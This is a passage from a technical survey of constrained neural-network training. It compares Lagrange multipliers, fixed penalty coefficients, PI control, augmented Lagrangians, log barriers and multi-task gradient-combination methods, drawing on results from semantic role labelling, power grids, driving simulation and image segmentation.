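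In semantic role labelling, the network marks who did what to whom in a sentence. One set of rules forbids impossible tag sequences, and another requires each marked stretch of words to match a phrase in the sentence's grammatical structure. In entity typing, the network reads mentions of an entity and picks its types from a hierarchy of more than 1,900. For this task, 1,891 rules make one type imply another, and about 555,000 forbid pairs such as "library" and "camera", so training involves more than half a million multipliers.

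The table compares the network trained with the rules to the same network trained without them. The score for role labelling is F1, which combines the share of marked stretches that are correct with the share of correct stretches that the network finds. For entity typing it is mean average precision, which is high when the network ranks correct types above incorrect ones.

| Task | Labelled data used | Score without rules | Score with rules | Violations without rules | Violations with rules |
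|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role labelling | 1% | 62.99 | 66.21 | 14,857 | 9,406 |
| Role labelling | 5% | 72.64 | 74.27 | 9,708 | 7,461 |
| Role labelling | 10% | 76.04 | 77.19 | 7,704 | 5,836 |
| Entity typing | 5% | 68.62 | 80.13 | 22,715 | 25 |
| Entity typing | 10% | 69.21 | 81.36 | 21,451 | 45 |
| Entity typing | 100% | 70.47 | 82.80 | 22,359 | 12 |

The scores rose in every row, so enforcing these rules did not reduce accuracy. The gain in role labelling shrank from 3.2 points to 1.2 as the labelled data grew. Many violations remained, which Nandwani and colleagues attribute to the phrase rules. The grammatical structure is available during training but not for test sentences, so the network has to learn part of the grammar to obey these rules.

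Nandwani and colleagues also tested a much simpler method, which did better on this task. They trained the network without rules, then used a decoder that excludes impossible tag sequences when producing the answer. With 1% of the data, this scored 67.90 and left 5,737 violations, better on both counts than training with multipliers. Combining the two methods raised the score to 68.71, but with 10% of the data, adding multipliers improved on the decoder alone by only 0.09 points.

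The gain in entity typing is far larger and hardly depends on the amount of data. Faulty labels are a likely reason. The training set describes 294,781 entities, and its labels break the implication rules 634,544 times, more than twice per entity, presumably because annotators left out types that follow from others. Without the rules, twenty times as much data raised the score by less than two points. With the rules, a network scored 83.81 when it had labels for 10% of the data and used the rest unlabelled, but 82.80 when it had all the labels. Nandwani and colleagues suspect that the extra labels added errors. If so, a sound rule made up for bad labels, an effect that Flinkow and colleagues tried and failed to produce in 2023.

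The third task was to tag names of people, places and organisations, together with each word's part of speech. The training sets ranged from 400 to 37,206 sentences, and the results are averages over ten random samples of each size. Training with multipliers kept violations close to zero at every size and raised F1 most when data were scarce. Adding unlabelled sentences brought a further gain. Enforcing the rules only at test time made prediction take 3 to 15 times as long.

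A reviewer of *A Primal Dual Formulation For Deep Learning With Constraints* (NeurIPS 2019) noticed that with the full 37,000 sentences, the tagger scored best when the rules were enforced only at test time, even though many violations remained. They remained because Nandwani and colleagues stopped the procedure early. When they let it run until every rule held, the score fell below the baseline.

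### The comparison with a fixed coefficient

None of these baselines used the rules with a constant λ. Another reviewer asked how much the method gains over a fixed coefficient, and suggested testing the same λ for every rule and comparing computing time. The published paper addresses this in a paragraph comparing the multipliers with the constant-λ approach of Diligenti et al. (2017) on the entity-typing task.

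With the best constant λ, the constant method performed about as well as learned multipliers, but finding that value took an extensive search, and the results varied a lot with λ. Nandwani and colleagues add that the constant method scored best when λ was the average of their learned multipliers. The paragraph in which they report this comparison includes no scores or training times. The reviewer moved to acceptance after the reply, mainly because it settled doubts about the reported numbers, and listed avoiding a grid search as one of the method's benefits.

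Half a million separate multipliers, changing throughout training, did no better than one well-chosen constant. On this task, their benefit came from finding that constant. Chen and colleagues got a similar result for one of their two architectures when they retrained with GradNorm's average coefficients.

An engineer avoids the search for a coefficient only if the dual step size doesn't need careful tuning too. Ramirez and colleagues tested this on their classifier with the 70% requirement. Of the twenty fixed coefficients they had tried, the fourteen smallest left the average probability at 54% or lower, and the other six pushed it to 75% or more. When they used the same twenty values as dual step sizes, fifteen reached the 70% target, and the five smallest failed only because λ grew too slowly to get there before training ended. Accuracy was 84% in the runs that reached the target, compared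 with 74% for the fixed coefficient that met the requirement by the smallest margin.

They concede that a finer grid might have included a suitable coefficient between 1 and 2.15. The comparison also favours multipliers more than one using a DL2 property would. In their task, overshooting the requirement reduces accuracy, so a fixed coefficient has to be set precisely. With a hinge loss, any coefficient above the threshold is enough, so a multiplier helps by reaching the threshold from below, without the swings that a far too large λ can cause.

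### The Lagrangian dual framework

Fioretto, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Duality for Constrained Deep Learning*, included a fixed coefficient in every experiment. Their method is simpler than that of Nandwani and colleagues. The network trains for one full pass through the data with λ held constant, and each λ then rises by the dual step size times the total violation over that pass before the next pass. λ starts at zero, but there is no warm-up phase. The framework accepts either signed or hinged violations.

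Their main application is controlling power grids. An exact solver can find the cheapest generator settings for a given demand while respecting the laws of electricity and equipment limits, but it is slow. Fioretto and colleagues trained networks to imitate the solver, using 4,000 solved cases per grid, and wrote the physical laws and limits as constraints. They did the same for compressors in gas pipelines. Two further experiments concern properties of the network as a whole. In one, the network predicts the error of a computation run at reduced numerical precision, and more precision must never lead to a larger predicted error. In the other, a classifier must give positive predictions equally often to two groups of people.

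The table gives one or two measures from each.

| Experiment | Measure | No constraints | λ fixed at 1 | Learned λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid, 118 nodes | Voltage error (%) | 7.152 | 0.117 | 0.029 |
| Power grid, 118 nodes | Voltage correction needed to obey the limits (%) | 3.439 | 0.096 | 0.087 |
| Gas network, 24 pipes | Flow error (%) | 0.0029 | 0.0592 | 0.0007 |
| Precision, 200 training examples | Violations | 9.6 | 35.8 | 7.4 |
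| Bank customers | Accuracy (%) | 82.57 | 77.44 | 81.35 |
| Bank customers | Gap between groups | 0.447 | 0.452 | 0.122 |

On the power grids, the constraints made predictions much more accurate. The solver's answers already satisfy the constraints, so the two losses have a common minimum and there is no trade-off between them. Most of the reduction in violations came from adding the constraints. Learning λ reduced the required voltage correction only from 0.096% to 0.087%. The constrained power models also used a hot start (information about a nearby state of the grid), which may explain part of their lead over the unconstrained network.

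The other rows show that an arbitrary coefficient can perform badly. On the gas networks, eight of nine error measures were worse with λ = 1 than with no constraints, while none were worse with the learned multipliers. On the bank data, λ = 1 lowered accuracy by five points without narrowing the gap between the groups. The learned multiplier cut the gap by almost three quarters and lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. The two methods performed more similarly on the Adult income dataset. Accuracy was 83.3% with either, and the gap fell from 0.185 to 0.063 with the fixed coefficient and to 0.055 with the learned one.

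But nothing suggests that λ = 1 was a good choice. In the precision experiment it nearly quadrupled the violations. A penalty that training minimises properly cannot increase the property loss on the training data, so the problem was probably in the optimisation or in generalising to new cases. A smaller constant might have worked much better. Fioretto and colleagues did not search for one or retrain with their final multipliers held constant, so these experiments show that learned multipliers beat an untuned λ of 1 but leave open whether they would beat a well-chosen constant.

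The improvement on test cases was large but incomplete. *Optimization Learning* (2025) notes that this approach sometimes cuts violations substantially, but the trained network almost always breaks some constraint on a case it has not seen. An operator still has to correct the network's output before using it, so Fioretto and colleagues measured the size of that correction.

### Rules about sequences of events

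Most recent uses of multipliers on logical formulas are in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The formulas are usually written in a temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. A typical formula is "never collide, and eventually reach the destination".

Such rules suit a multiplier with a tolerance, because the agent's average violation can lie above or below a stated limit. *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation* (2022) describes an early version, in which the coefficient on the formula rises when the agent's behaviour fails the requirement and falls when the behaviour meets it. *ILCL* (2025) infers the formula itself from demonstrations, then trains an agent to obey it, using a multiplier on a violation clipped between zero and an upper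 limit. The upper limit keeps one disastrous attempt from raising λ too far.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, provide the most detailed figures. LTL is linear temporal logic, and PPO is a widely used algorithm for training agents. Their method converts each rule into a small state machine that follows events as they happen and charges a cost when the agent breaks the rule. Each rule k has its own multiplier and its own limit d:

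new λₖ = max(0, λₖ + dual step size × (average cost of rule k − dₖ)).

They tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator, with rules against collisions, leaving the road and crossing lane markings. The figures after ± give the spread over three random seeds.

| Method | Collision rate | Share of route completed | Average cost | Final λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without rules | 0.262 ± 0.115 | 0.013 ± 0.008 | – | – |
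| With rules, limit 0.02 | 0.143 ± 0.110 | 0.077 ± 0.107 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| With rules, limit 0.1 | 0.170 ± 0.148 | 0.236 ± 0.037 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

With the looser limit, the average cost ended below the limit, so λ correctly fell back to zero. With the stricter limit, the cost was still 0.25 and λ had reached only 0.03. That cost is over ten times the limit if the two are on the same scale. Either the dual step size was too small or training was too short for λ to grow enough.

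Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the stricter version's collision rate was 45% lower than plain PPO's. With three seeds and results that varied this widely between them, that difference is only about 1.3 times its standard error. The improvement in route completion under the looser limit is much clearer, although the car still covered less than a quarter of its route.

Dual step sizes of 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.01 gave collision rates of 0.160, 0.243 and 0.233, with spreads of 0.06 to 0.10, so three seeds are too few to show whether the step size matters. In a simpler simulation, where a robot crosses coloured zones in a prescribed order, raising the limit from 0.03 to 0.10 lowered the final λ from 0.0072 to 0.0002. This matches the theory, since a looser limit needs a smaller penalty. But Zhang and colleagues also raised the dual step size, so the limit may not be the only cause. The rate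 of hitting walls, this simulation's safety measure, can't identify the cause either, because walls are part of the reward and not of the temporal rules.

Outside reinforcement learning, *Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) applies multipliers to a classifier that looks for false statements in language model output. Its constraints require consistency between paraphrases, much as a robustness rule requires consistency between similar images. Each constraint has its own multiplier and dual step size, and the multipliers can fall because the violations are signed.

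The comparisons of differentiable logics by Fischer, Flinkow and their colleagues used fixed coefficients, GradNorm or the gradient ratio, not multipliers. Their properties must hold over regions of inputs, so a multiplier would depend on the violation at x\*, the worst point that the counterexample search finds. When the search misses a worse point, the measured violation is too small and λ rises too little. If the search finds no violation on an input that breaks the rule, a hinged multiplier stays the same, and one with a tolerance falls.

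## When multiplier updates oscillate, diverge or fall short

A multiplier is a running total of violations, so it depends on the whole training run so far. This caused no problem in the one-parameter run that halved the violation at each update, because training fully minimised over θ between updates. Training a real network takes only one or a few gradient steps between updates, so λ can grow faster than θ adjusts to it.

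### Why multipliers overshoot

Suppose θ starts at 1, the minimum of the task loss, and λ starts at 0. Each step adds 0.1 × (θ − 0.4) to λ, then moves θ by one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1. After 13 steps λ has passed its correct value of 0.6, but θ is still at 0.67, above the limit of 0.4. λ therefore keeps growing and reaches 0.77 by the time θ gets down to 0.4. λ then starts to fall, but θ still drops to 0.31, where the task loss is 0.24 instead of the 0.18 at θ = 0.4. θ then swings back, and the swings gradually die out. When both step sizes are small, θ oscillates in this example whenever the dual step size is more than a quarter of the learning rate.

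In *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) measured how overshooting affects accuracy. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and allowed each constrained layer to keep at most 30% of its connections. With ordinary multiplier updates, the layers ended between 5 and 28 percentage points below the limit, and test accuracy was 84.1%. A damped update brought every layer to within two points of the limit and raised test accuracy to 86.2%.

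Momentum, which speeds up ordinary gradient descent by carrying over part of the previous step, tends to make the problem worse because it keeps raising λ strongly when the violation is already shrinking. Another remedy, the dual restart, resets λ to zero as soon as the constraint holds with a margin. A single lucky mini-batch can trigger it by mistake. With a DL2 loss and zero tolerance, it never triggers because the loss cannot go below zero.

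### PI control and the augmented Lagrangian

The damped update comes from control engineering. Write v for the current violation, P(θ) − ε, and s for the dual step size. Proportional-integral (PI) control uses

new λ = max(0, λ + s × v + κ × (v − previous v)).

The last term lowers λ when the violation is shrinking, even if the rule is still broken. For example, if the violation has just dropped from 0.3 to 0.2, the term subtracts 0.1κ from λ. Ignoring the floor at zero, λ is the sum of an integral part, which adds up past violations, and a proportional part, which is κ times the current violation. With a hinged violation, the integral part still never falls, but the proportional part disappears once the rule holds.

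The augmented Lagrangian is an older method that changes the loss instead of the update:

T(θ) + (max(0, λ + c × v)² − λ²)/(2c).

When the network breaks the rule, the augmented Lagrangian equals T(θ) + λv + (c/2)v², which is the ordinary Lagrangian plus a squared penalty. It has the same gradient as the total loss with the coefficient fixed at max(0, λ + cv). After each minimisation, λ increases by cv.

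The multiplier removes the main weakness of the squared penalty, which is that it needs a large coefficient (99 to bring the violation down to 0.006). With c fixed at 9, successive minimisations in the one-parameter example leave violations of 0.06, 0.006 and 0.0006, while the curvature stays at 10. The penalty also damps the multiplier. When the run that overshot to 0.31 is repeated using an augmented Lagrangian with c = 1 and the same step sizes, θ reaches 0.41 after 50 steps and never drops below 0.4.

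Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, proved that for equality constraints the two methods move the network's parameters along the same path when κ = c and the starting multipliers match, even with optimizers such as Adam. For inequality constraints the paths can differ, but both methods are stable at the same solutions.

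Damping can also make a solution reachable. In the cosine problem, ordinary multiplier updates never converge to the right answer, because the Lagrangian curves downwards at that point for every λ. Ramirez and colleagues used PI control with κ = 12 and reached the right answer at all eight limits they tested, from 0.1 to 0.8. For a limit of 0.6, the added penalty makes the curvature positive once c exceeds about 1.95.

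PI control is equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian only if the network takes a single step between multiplier updates. From the second step on, PI control keeps λ fixed, whereas the augmented Lagrangian keeps adjusting its coefficient as the violation changes. Nandwani and colleagues increase the number of steps between updates as training proceeds, and Fioretto and colleagues make a full pass through the data between updates. For schedules like these, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian.

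Damping adds a setting to tune. A large κ or c makes the problem badly conditioned, as a large squared penalty does, and the proportional part passes noise in the measured violation directly to λ. In a fairness experiment, Sohrabi and colleagues found that the multipliers were unstable until the proportional part used a running average of the violation instead of its current value. Training accuracy was then 92.4%, compared with 89% for ordinary updates, and the largest violation was about 1.7% with either method. Each property may also need its own setting. *An adaptive augmented Lagrangian method for training physics and equality constrained artificial neural networks* (2023) warns that using the same c for different types of constraint can make training unstable.

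### When no network can satisfy the property

Suppose that θ cannot go below 0.5, perhaps because the network is too small, but the rule requires at most 0.4. With full minimisation and a dual step size of 0.5, λ rises to 0.525 in three updates and θ reaches 0.5. The violation then stays at 0.1, so every further update adds 0.05 to λ, which is about 5.4 after 100 updates and about 50 after 1,000. λ never converges because the dual function is 0.125 + 0.1λ from λ = 0.5 onwards, which has no maximum. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) states more generally that an infeasible problem has an infinite multiplier.

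In this example θ stays at 0.5, but a network has other parameters that the multiplier can change in ways that raise the task loss. Suppose there is a second parameter ψ, whose task loss is (ψ − 1)²/2, and the rule requires θ + ψ/100 to be at most 0.4. The rule can now be satisfied, but only if ψ falls to −10, which raises the task loss by 60.5. Multiplier updates will move ψ to that value as λ climbs to 1,100.

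Ramirez and colleagues suggest treating endless multiplier growth as a diagnostic, since it often means the network cannot satisfy the constraint. Such growth is weaker evidence of this when the property loss is hinged, because the multiplier then never falls and some logics leave a small violation at any probability strictly between 0 and 1.

The simplest remedy is a tolerance. Allowing a violation of 0.1 makes the original example feasible, but the engineer has to know that 0.1 is enough. A resilient formulation, which *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) credits to Hounie and colleagues, lets training choose the tolerance u and charges (β/2)u² for it. The cheapest u for a given λ is λ/β, so the update becomes

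new λ = max(0, λ + s × (v − λ/β)).

The new term lowers λ more as λ grows. With β = 10 and θ stuck at 0.5, λ settles at 1, where the two terms cancel. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) solves the same kind of problem by training the tolerances directly with gradient descent.

This also relaxes feasible rules. If θ is free to move, β = 10 leaves a violation of 0.6/11, or about 0.055, the same as a squared penalty with a fixed coefficient of 10. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) notes, for language models, that the original constraint is recovered only as β goes to infinity.

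*Everywhere Learning* proves that capping λ is instead equivalent to penalizing violations in proportion to their size, with a hinge penalty whose fixed coefficient is the cap. In the one-parameter example, any cap above 0.6 still enforces the feasible rule exactly, and in the infeasible case λ stops at the cap. When every training example has its own multiplier, a cap tends to concentrate violations on the few examples where satisfying the rule would raise the task loss most, whereas a quadratic penalty spreads small violations over many examples.

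Either remedy requires the engineer to choose a coefficient again. For a hinge loss, a cap is easier to set because it only has to exceed the multipliers of the examples that must satisfy the constraint.

### Violations that the search does not find

The harm a weak counterexample search does to λ depends on the type of error. If the search always returns half the violation, λ grows half as fast but still stops growing at θ = 0.4. If it always underestimates the violation by 0.1, λ stops growing at θ = 0.5, and changing the dual step size cannot remove the remaining violation.

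*Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* gives an example with a fixed grid instead of a search. A small network had to fit 100 noisy observations with a curve that never falls. Training checked the slope at 200 points, and the final test checked it at 10,000. The table averages results over 100 random seeds.

| Method | Mean error on the data | Test points that break the rule | Runs with no violation |
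|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.078 | 24% | 0 |
| Hinge penalty | 0.092 | 0.6% | 2 |
| Multipliers | 0.091 | 2.0% | 2 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.093 | 0.5% | 73 |
| Neural slack variable | 0.096 | 0% | 100 |

Plain multipliers did no better than a penalty, while the augmented Lagrangian did far better than both at almost the same error. Part of the problem is that a hinge penalty, or a multiplier that has dropped to zero, has no effect at a point once the rule holds there, so fitting the data can bring the violation back. The neural slack variable is a second network that outputs only permitted slopes, which the first network trains to match. Because the match is never perfect, some gradient remains after the rule holds, much as it does under QLL.

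Besides drift, another cause is that training can miss violations. In a variant with a more flexible network, the penalty loss fell to zero on the training points while violations remained between them. The curve in this example had a single input, but the region around an image has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so there is far more room for missed violations. These don't affect the updates to λ, so the remedies are a stronger search or a stricter rule during training.

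### One grid of values, used as coefficients and as dual step sizes

The best evidence that multipliers are easy to tune is the experiment by Ramirez and colleagues in which fifteen of the twenty dual step sizes reached the 70% target. The experiment's details explain why such a wide range of step sizes worked. The classifier was linear, and its data were 400 points in a plane, half from each class. Without the constraint, it was 99.75% accurate and gave class 0 an average probability of 50%. Raising that average to 70% meant misclassifying some points, so the constraint conflicted with accuracy.

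The fifteen successful step sizes ran from 0.00215 to 100, and λ ended between 1.83 and 1.86 in every case. One of the five failures was a step size of zero, which cannot move λ. The other four raised λ too slowly. The violation started at 0.2, so in 10,000 updates λ could grow by at most 2,000 times the step size, and reaching 1.83 required a step size of at least 0.0009. The step size needed in practice is larger, because the violation shrinks as λ grows. With a step size of 0.001, λ had reached 1.63 and the average probability was 59.6%.

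This calculation also gives a rough lower limit for the dual step size in other settings. The limit is the λ that training will need, divided by the product of the initial violation and the number of updates. An engineer does not know the needed λ in advance, but a guess within a factor of ten is good enough if the workable range spans more than four orders of magnitude.

However, the experiment was much easier than property-driven training. It had one constraint and a model with three parameters, and it used all the data at every step, so each update to λ was based on the exact violation. The twenty runs therefore could not show how mini-batches or a faulty counterexample search affect λ.

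Ramirez and colleagues see the difficulties of constrained training as a reason to improve the methods rather than abandon them, because training with a fixed penalty involves the same noisy, non-convex problem. They concede that current methods do not work "out of the box", mainly because damping coefficients need tuning for each new problem. They recommend starting with ordinary multiplier updates and adding damping only if training oscillates or fails to converge.

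### Image segmentation and log barriers

Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues (2022) are much less optimistic in *Constrained deep networks*, writing that earlier studies had found that the advantages of multipliers over simple penalties "do not materialize in practice" for large image networks. In their own experiments, they used constraints instead of full pixel labels to train networks for segmentation, which means marking the pixels that belong to an object.

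In an artificial dataset, the network had to find the darker of two circles, given limits on the circle's size and the position of its centre. In prostate scans, the network was given a box around the prostate. The region it marked had to stay inside the box, be no larger than the box and cross every line through the box. The scores measure overlap with the correct region, from 0 to 1.

| Method | Circles | Prostate scans |
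|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multipliers | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| Hinged multipliers | 0.798 | 0.000 |
| Penalty | 0.712 | 0.000 |
| Log-barrier extension | 0.945 | 0.813 |
| Full pixel labels | 0.998 | 0.880 |

Hinged multipliers did beat the penalty on the circles. On the scans, three methods marked nothing, which satisfies two of the three kinds of constraint. Kervadec and colleagues blame competing constraints, because an update that fixes one can break another that had just been satisfied and so produced no gradient to keep it satisfied. *Constrained Deep Networks* (2019), a longer version of the paper, adds that sharing one multiplier among many images makes it harder to balance such constraints.

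These tasks differ from most property-driven training, where labels discourage empty answers. Kervadec and colleagues also did not test PI control or an augmented Lagrangian. Their multipliers slowed training by nearly 25% because updating λ required an extra pass through the training set, while the slowdown for Ramirez and colleagues was at most about 5%. In property-driven training, such a pass would mean repeating the counterexample search, so reusing the violations already found for the network's update takes much less computation.

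The log barrier replaces the multiplier with a function of the violation v that rises steeply as v approaches zero from below. An ordinary barrier is infinite for a broken rule, so training would have to start from a network that already obeys. The extension continues the curve as a straight line:

- −log(−v)/t when v is at most −1/t²;
- tv + (1 + 2 log t)/t when v is larger.

The slope acts as an implicit multiplier. It is 1/(t × |v|) on the curved part and t on the straight part, so it never exceeds t. Training starts with a small t and raises it after each pass.

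In the one-parameter example, θ settles at 0.16 when t is 5, at 0.368 when t is 50 and at 0.397 when t is 500. It approaches the boundary from the permitted side, whereas with a squared penalty it always stays on the wrong side. For convex problems, Kervadec and colleagues prove that a solution obeying N constraints has a task loss at most N/t above the best possible. In the example, that limit is 0.02 at t = 50, and the actual excess is 0.0195.

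A barrier needs a violation measure that can be negative. QLL provides one, but a DL2 or fuzzy loss with zero tolerance always stays on the barrier's linear part, where the method is equivalent to a penalty with coefficient t. A tolerance of ε helps only slightly. It lets the barrier act while the property loss is between 0 and ε, but the loss still has no gradient once the rule holds.

### Theoretical guarantees for networks

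In the cosine problem with a limit of 0.6, reversing the order of the game gave a value of 0.4 instead of the true 0.8. Richer models can close such gaps. For example, if a network can choose a different x for each input and the limit applies to the average of sin x, it can choose π/2 for 60% of inputs and 0 for the rest. The average sine is then 0.6 and the average cosine is 0.4, so the gap closes, but only because the network exceeds the limit on 60% of inputs.

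*Sufficiently Accurate Model Learning for Planning* (Zhang, Paternain and Ribeiro, 2021) bounds the difference between the best constrained task loss and the value obtained by optimising multipliers on sampled data. The bound becomes arbitrarily small with enough data and a rich enough model. It requires the losses to change at a limited rate as the model's outputs change, but they need not be convex. The bound applies only to the value of the solution, so it does not show that any particular trained network obeys the constraints.

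In *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024) show that a network that minimises the Lagrangian at the best λ has nearly the same constraint values as the ideal solution. They assume that the losses are convex in the network's outputs, though not in its parameters, that some function satisfies the constraints with a margin, and that the network can approximate any function in a broad class to within an error ν. The bound on the difference in constraint values shrinks with the square root of ν, so halving the bound requires reducing ν to a quarter of its value.

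In a fairness experiment by Elenter and colleagues, after accuracy had settled, the network violated at least one constraint in 85% of the plotted iterations. An engineer who stops training at an arbitrary iteration will therefore probably get a network that violates a constraint, and should check saved versions against the constraints before choosing one.

In *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026) show that, without assuming convexity, the optimal multipliers determine only the average constraint values over several near-best solutions, not the values for the solution that training returns. Earlier guarantees also included an error term that no amount of data could remove. Rahimi and colleagues can remove it under further conditions, but for kernel methods rather than neural networks.

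Barthakur and Chamon (*Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, 2025) extend the theory to constraints that must equal a target. They require that the model can move each constraint value slightly above and slightly below the target. They also warn against rewriting "h = 0" as "h² ≤ 0", because h² can never be negative, so the existing guarantees no longer apply.

The warning also applies to DL2 and fuzzy losses with zero tolerance, since neither can be negative. The table shows how the main assumptions apply to the simplest case, a rule that compares two of the network's outputs.

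| Assumption | DL2, zero tolerance | DL2, positive tolerance | QLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex in the outputs | yes | yes | yes |
| Limited rate of change | yes | yes | yes |
| No kinks | no | no | yes |
| Can hold with room to spare | never | if the average loss can go below the tolerance | if the rule can hold with a margin |
| A satisfied average means that every input obeys | yes | no | no |

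DL2 multiplies the two losses in an "or", which usually breaks convexity, and the fuzzy comparison that divides by the size of the numbers is not convex either. Training can still succeed when an assumption fails. At zero tolerance, the hinge in the one-parameter example has a finite multiplier, λ = 0.6, whereas the squared violation would need an infinite λ.

The last two rows conflict for DL2. With zero tolerance, the constraint on the average loss is equivalent to a rule about every input, but the theory doesn't cover the problem. A positive tolerance can make the theory apply again, but it allows some violations. Their extent is limited because the loss is never negative. For example, if the average is at most 0.001, at most 1% of inputs can have a loss of 0.1 or more.

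### From training data to new data

A rule that holds on every training example can still fail on new ones. *Everywhere Learning* studies rules that must hold for practically all inputs. The goal is a network that, with high probability over the choice of training data, obeys these rules on all but a small share of new inputs. It isn't enough for every network's average losses and violation rate on the training sample to be close to their true values, because rare inputs can have a large effect on the best achievable task loss, and a sample may contain none of them.

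Suppose a rule conflicts with the data only in a region that contains one input in a thousand. A training set of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of including no examples from that region, in which case the multiplier stays at zero and the conflict goes undetected during training. If one example does fall there, its multiplier may have to grow very large, and the result depends heavily on that example. Capping the multipliers limits this dependence, so it can improve generalisation as well as deal with infeasible rules, but it also permits violations where obeying the rule would increase the task loss most.

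These guarantees apply to inputs drawn at random from the same distribution as the training data. They are closer to constraint accuracy than to constraint security, because an attacker can deliberately choose from the small share of inputs that the theorem doesn't cover.

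## Combining gradients that point in opposing directions

Fixed coefficients, GradNorm and Lagrange multipliers all change the length of the property gradient before adding it to the task gradient, but they don't use the angle between the two. Researchers in multi-task learning have developed methods that use this angle, most of which are designed to find an update that lowers every loss.

Suppose a network has two parameters, its task gradient is (1, 0) and its property gradient is (−1, 1). A small descent step along a combined gradient lowers each loss by the learning rate times the inner product of the combined gradient with that loss's own gradient. The inner product of the two gradients is −1, so a step along the task gradient alone lowers the task loss by 1 per unit of learning rate and raises the property loss by the same amount, which is a gradient conflict. The plain sum of the gradients,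 (0, 1), lowers the property loss by 1 per unit of learning rate, but its inner product with the task gradient is zero, so the task loss does not change to first order.

A smaller coefficient would help both losses. With the property gradient multiplied by λ, the sum is (1 − λ, λ). The task loss then falls by 1 − λ and the property loss by 2λ − 1, so both fall for any λ between 0.5 and 1. For other conflicting gradients at an angle φ, let k = −cos φ. Both losses fall when

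k × ‖∇T‖/‖∇P‖ < λ < (1/k) × ‖∇T‖/‖∇P‖.

As the gradients approach opposite directions, k approaches 1 and the range narrows. At 180 degrees it contains only one value, at which the two contributions cancel. In this example, the gradient-ratio rule with α = 0.5 gives a λ of 0.35, which is below the range, so the violation grows.

### PCGrad and MGDA

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed PCGrad, short for projecting conflicting gradients. It needs the gradient of each loss separately. If their inner product is negative, PCGrad removes from each gradient the part that lies along the other:

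- the task gradient becomes (1, 0) + 0.5 × (−1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5);
- the property gradient becomes (−1, 1) + 1 × (1, 0) = (0, 1).

Their sum is (0.5, 1.5), which lowers the task loss by 0.5 and the property loss by 1. PCGrad adds gradients that do not conflict without changing them. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) show in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* that PCGrad amounts to rescaling the losses at every step. Here it is equivalent to setting λ to 0.75 and doubling the learning rate.

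When two gradients conflict, PCGrad lowers each loss by sin² φ times the reduction from following that loss's gradient alone, where φ is the angle between the two gradients. This factor is 0.5 at 135 degrees, the angle in this example, and 0.03 at 170 degrees. It does not depend on the length of the other gradient. If a change of units makes the property gradient ten times as long, following the plain sum raises the task loss by 9, whereas PCGrad still lowers it by 0.5.

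Yu and colleagues do not consider conflict between gradients harmful in itself, since the plain sum still lowers the total loss. They expect harm when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the loss curves sharply. A step then lowers the dominant loss less, and raises the other loss more, than their gradients predict. Their theorem about when PCGrad beats the plain sum after one step also requires a learning rate above a certain threshold.

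The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) is older. *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018) adapted it to deep networks. MGDA takes the shortest vector of the form

a × (task gradient) + (1 − a) × (property gradient), with a between 0 and 1.

In the example, the squared length is 5a² − 6a + 2, which is smallest at a = 0.6. The resulting vector, (0.2, 0.4), lowers both losses by 0.2. The decreases are equal because the shortest vector is perpendicular to the line joining the tips of the two gradients.

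Because of this equality, raising the coefficient on a property loss can weaken its effect. If the coefficient is raised tenfold, the property gradient becomes ten times as long and MGDA returns about (0.45, 0.50). The task loss then falls by 0.45, while the property loss in its original units falls by only 0.045. The original software rescales the gradients before combining them, using their lengths and the loss values, so the balance also depends on the choice of rescaling.

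PCGrad needs one backward pass per loss, so it needs two for a task loss and one property loss. The 2018 paper avoids most of this extra work with an approximation that needs only one pass. As with GradNorm, the extra pass matters little when training includes a counterexample search.

### CAGrad, ConFIG and Jacobian descent

*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduces CAGrad, which starts from the average of the gradients, here (0, 0.5). It considers every vector whose distance from the average is at most c times the average's length, and picks the one that makes the smallest fall in any loss as large as possible. With c = 0.5, the result is (0.25, 0.5). Setting c to zero gives ordinary gradient descent, and a very large c gives the direction of MGDA. At each step, CAGrad needs every loss's gradient and solves a small optimisation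 problem with one unknown per loss. With many losses, it can sample a few of them to save time.

Liu, Chu and Thuerey (2024) designed ConFIG for physics-informed networks. For two losses, it removes the conflicting part of each gradient, as PCGrad does, then scales the remainders to equal length and adds them. Their sum bisects the angle between the original gradients, so λ is ‖∇T‖/‖∇P‖, as in the gradient-ratio rule with α = 1. ConFIG differs from that rule in the length of its update, which it shortens as the conflict grows. PCGrad's update for two losses has the same direction as ConFIG's only if the gradients are equally long, although Liu, Chu and Thuerey write that the directions match whenever there are two losses.

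A variant called M-ConFIG computes one loss's gradient per step and uses running averages for the others. With three losses, each step took about 56% as long as a step of ordinary training on their sum. In property-driven training, the counterexample search would run only every second step.

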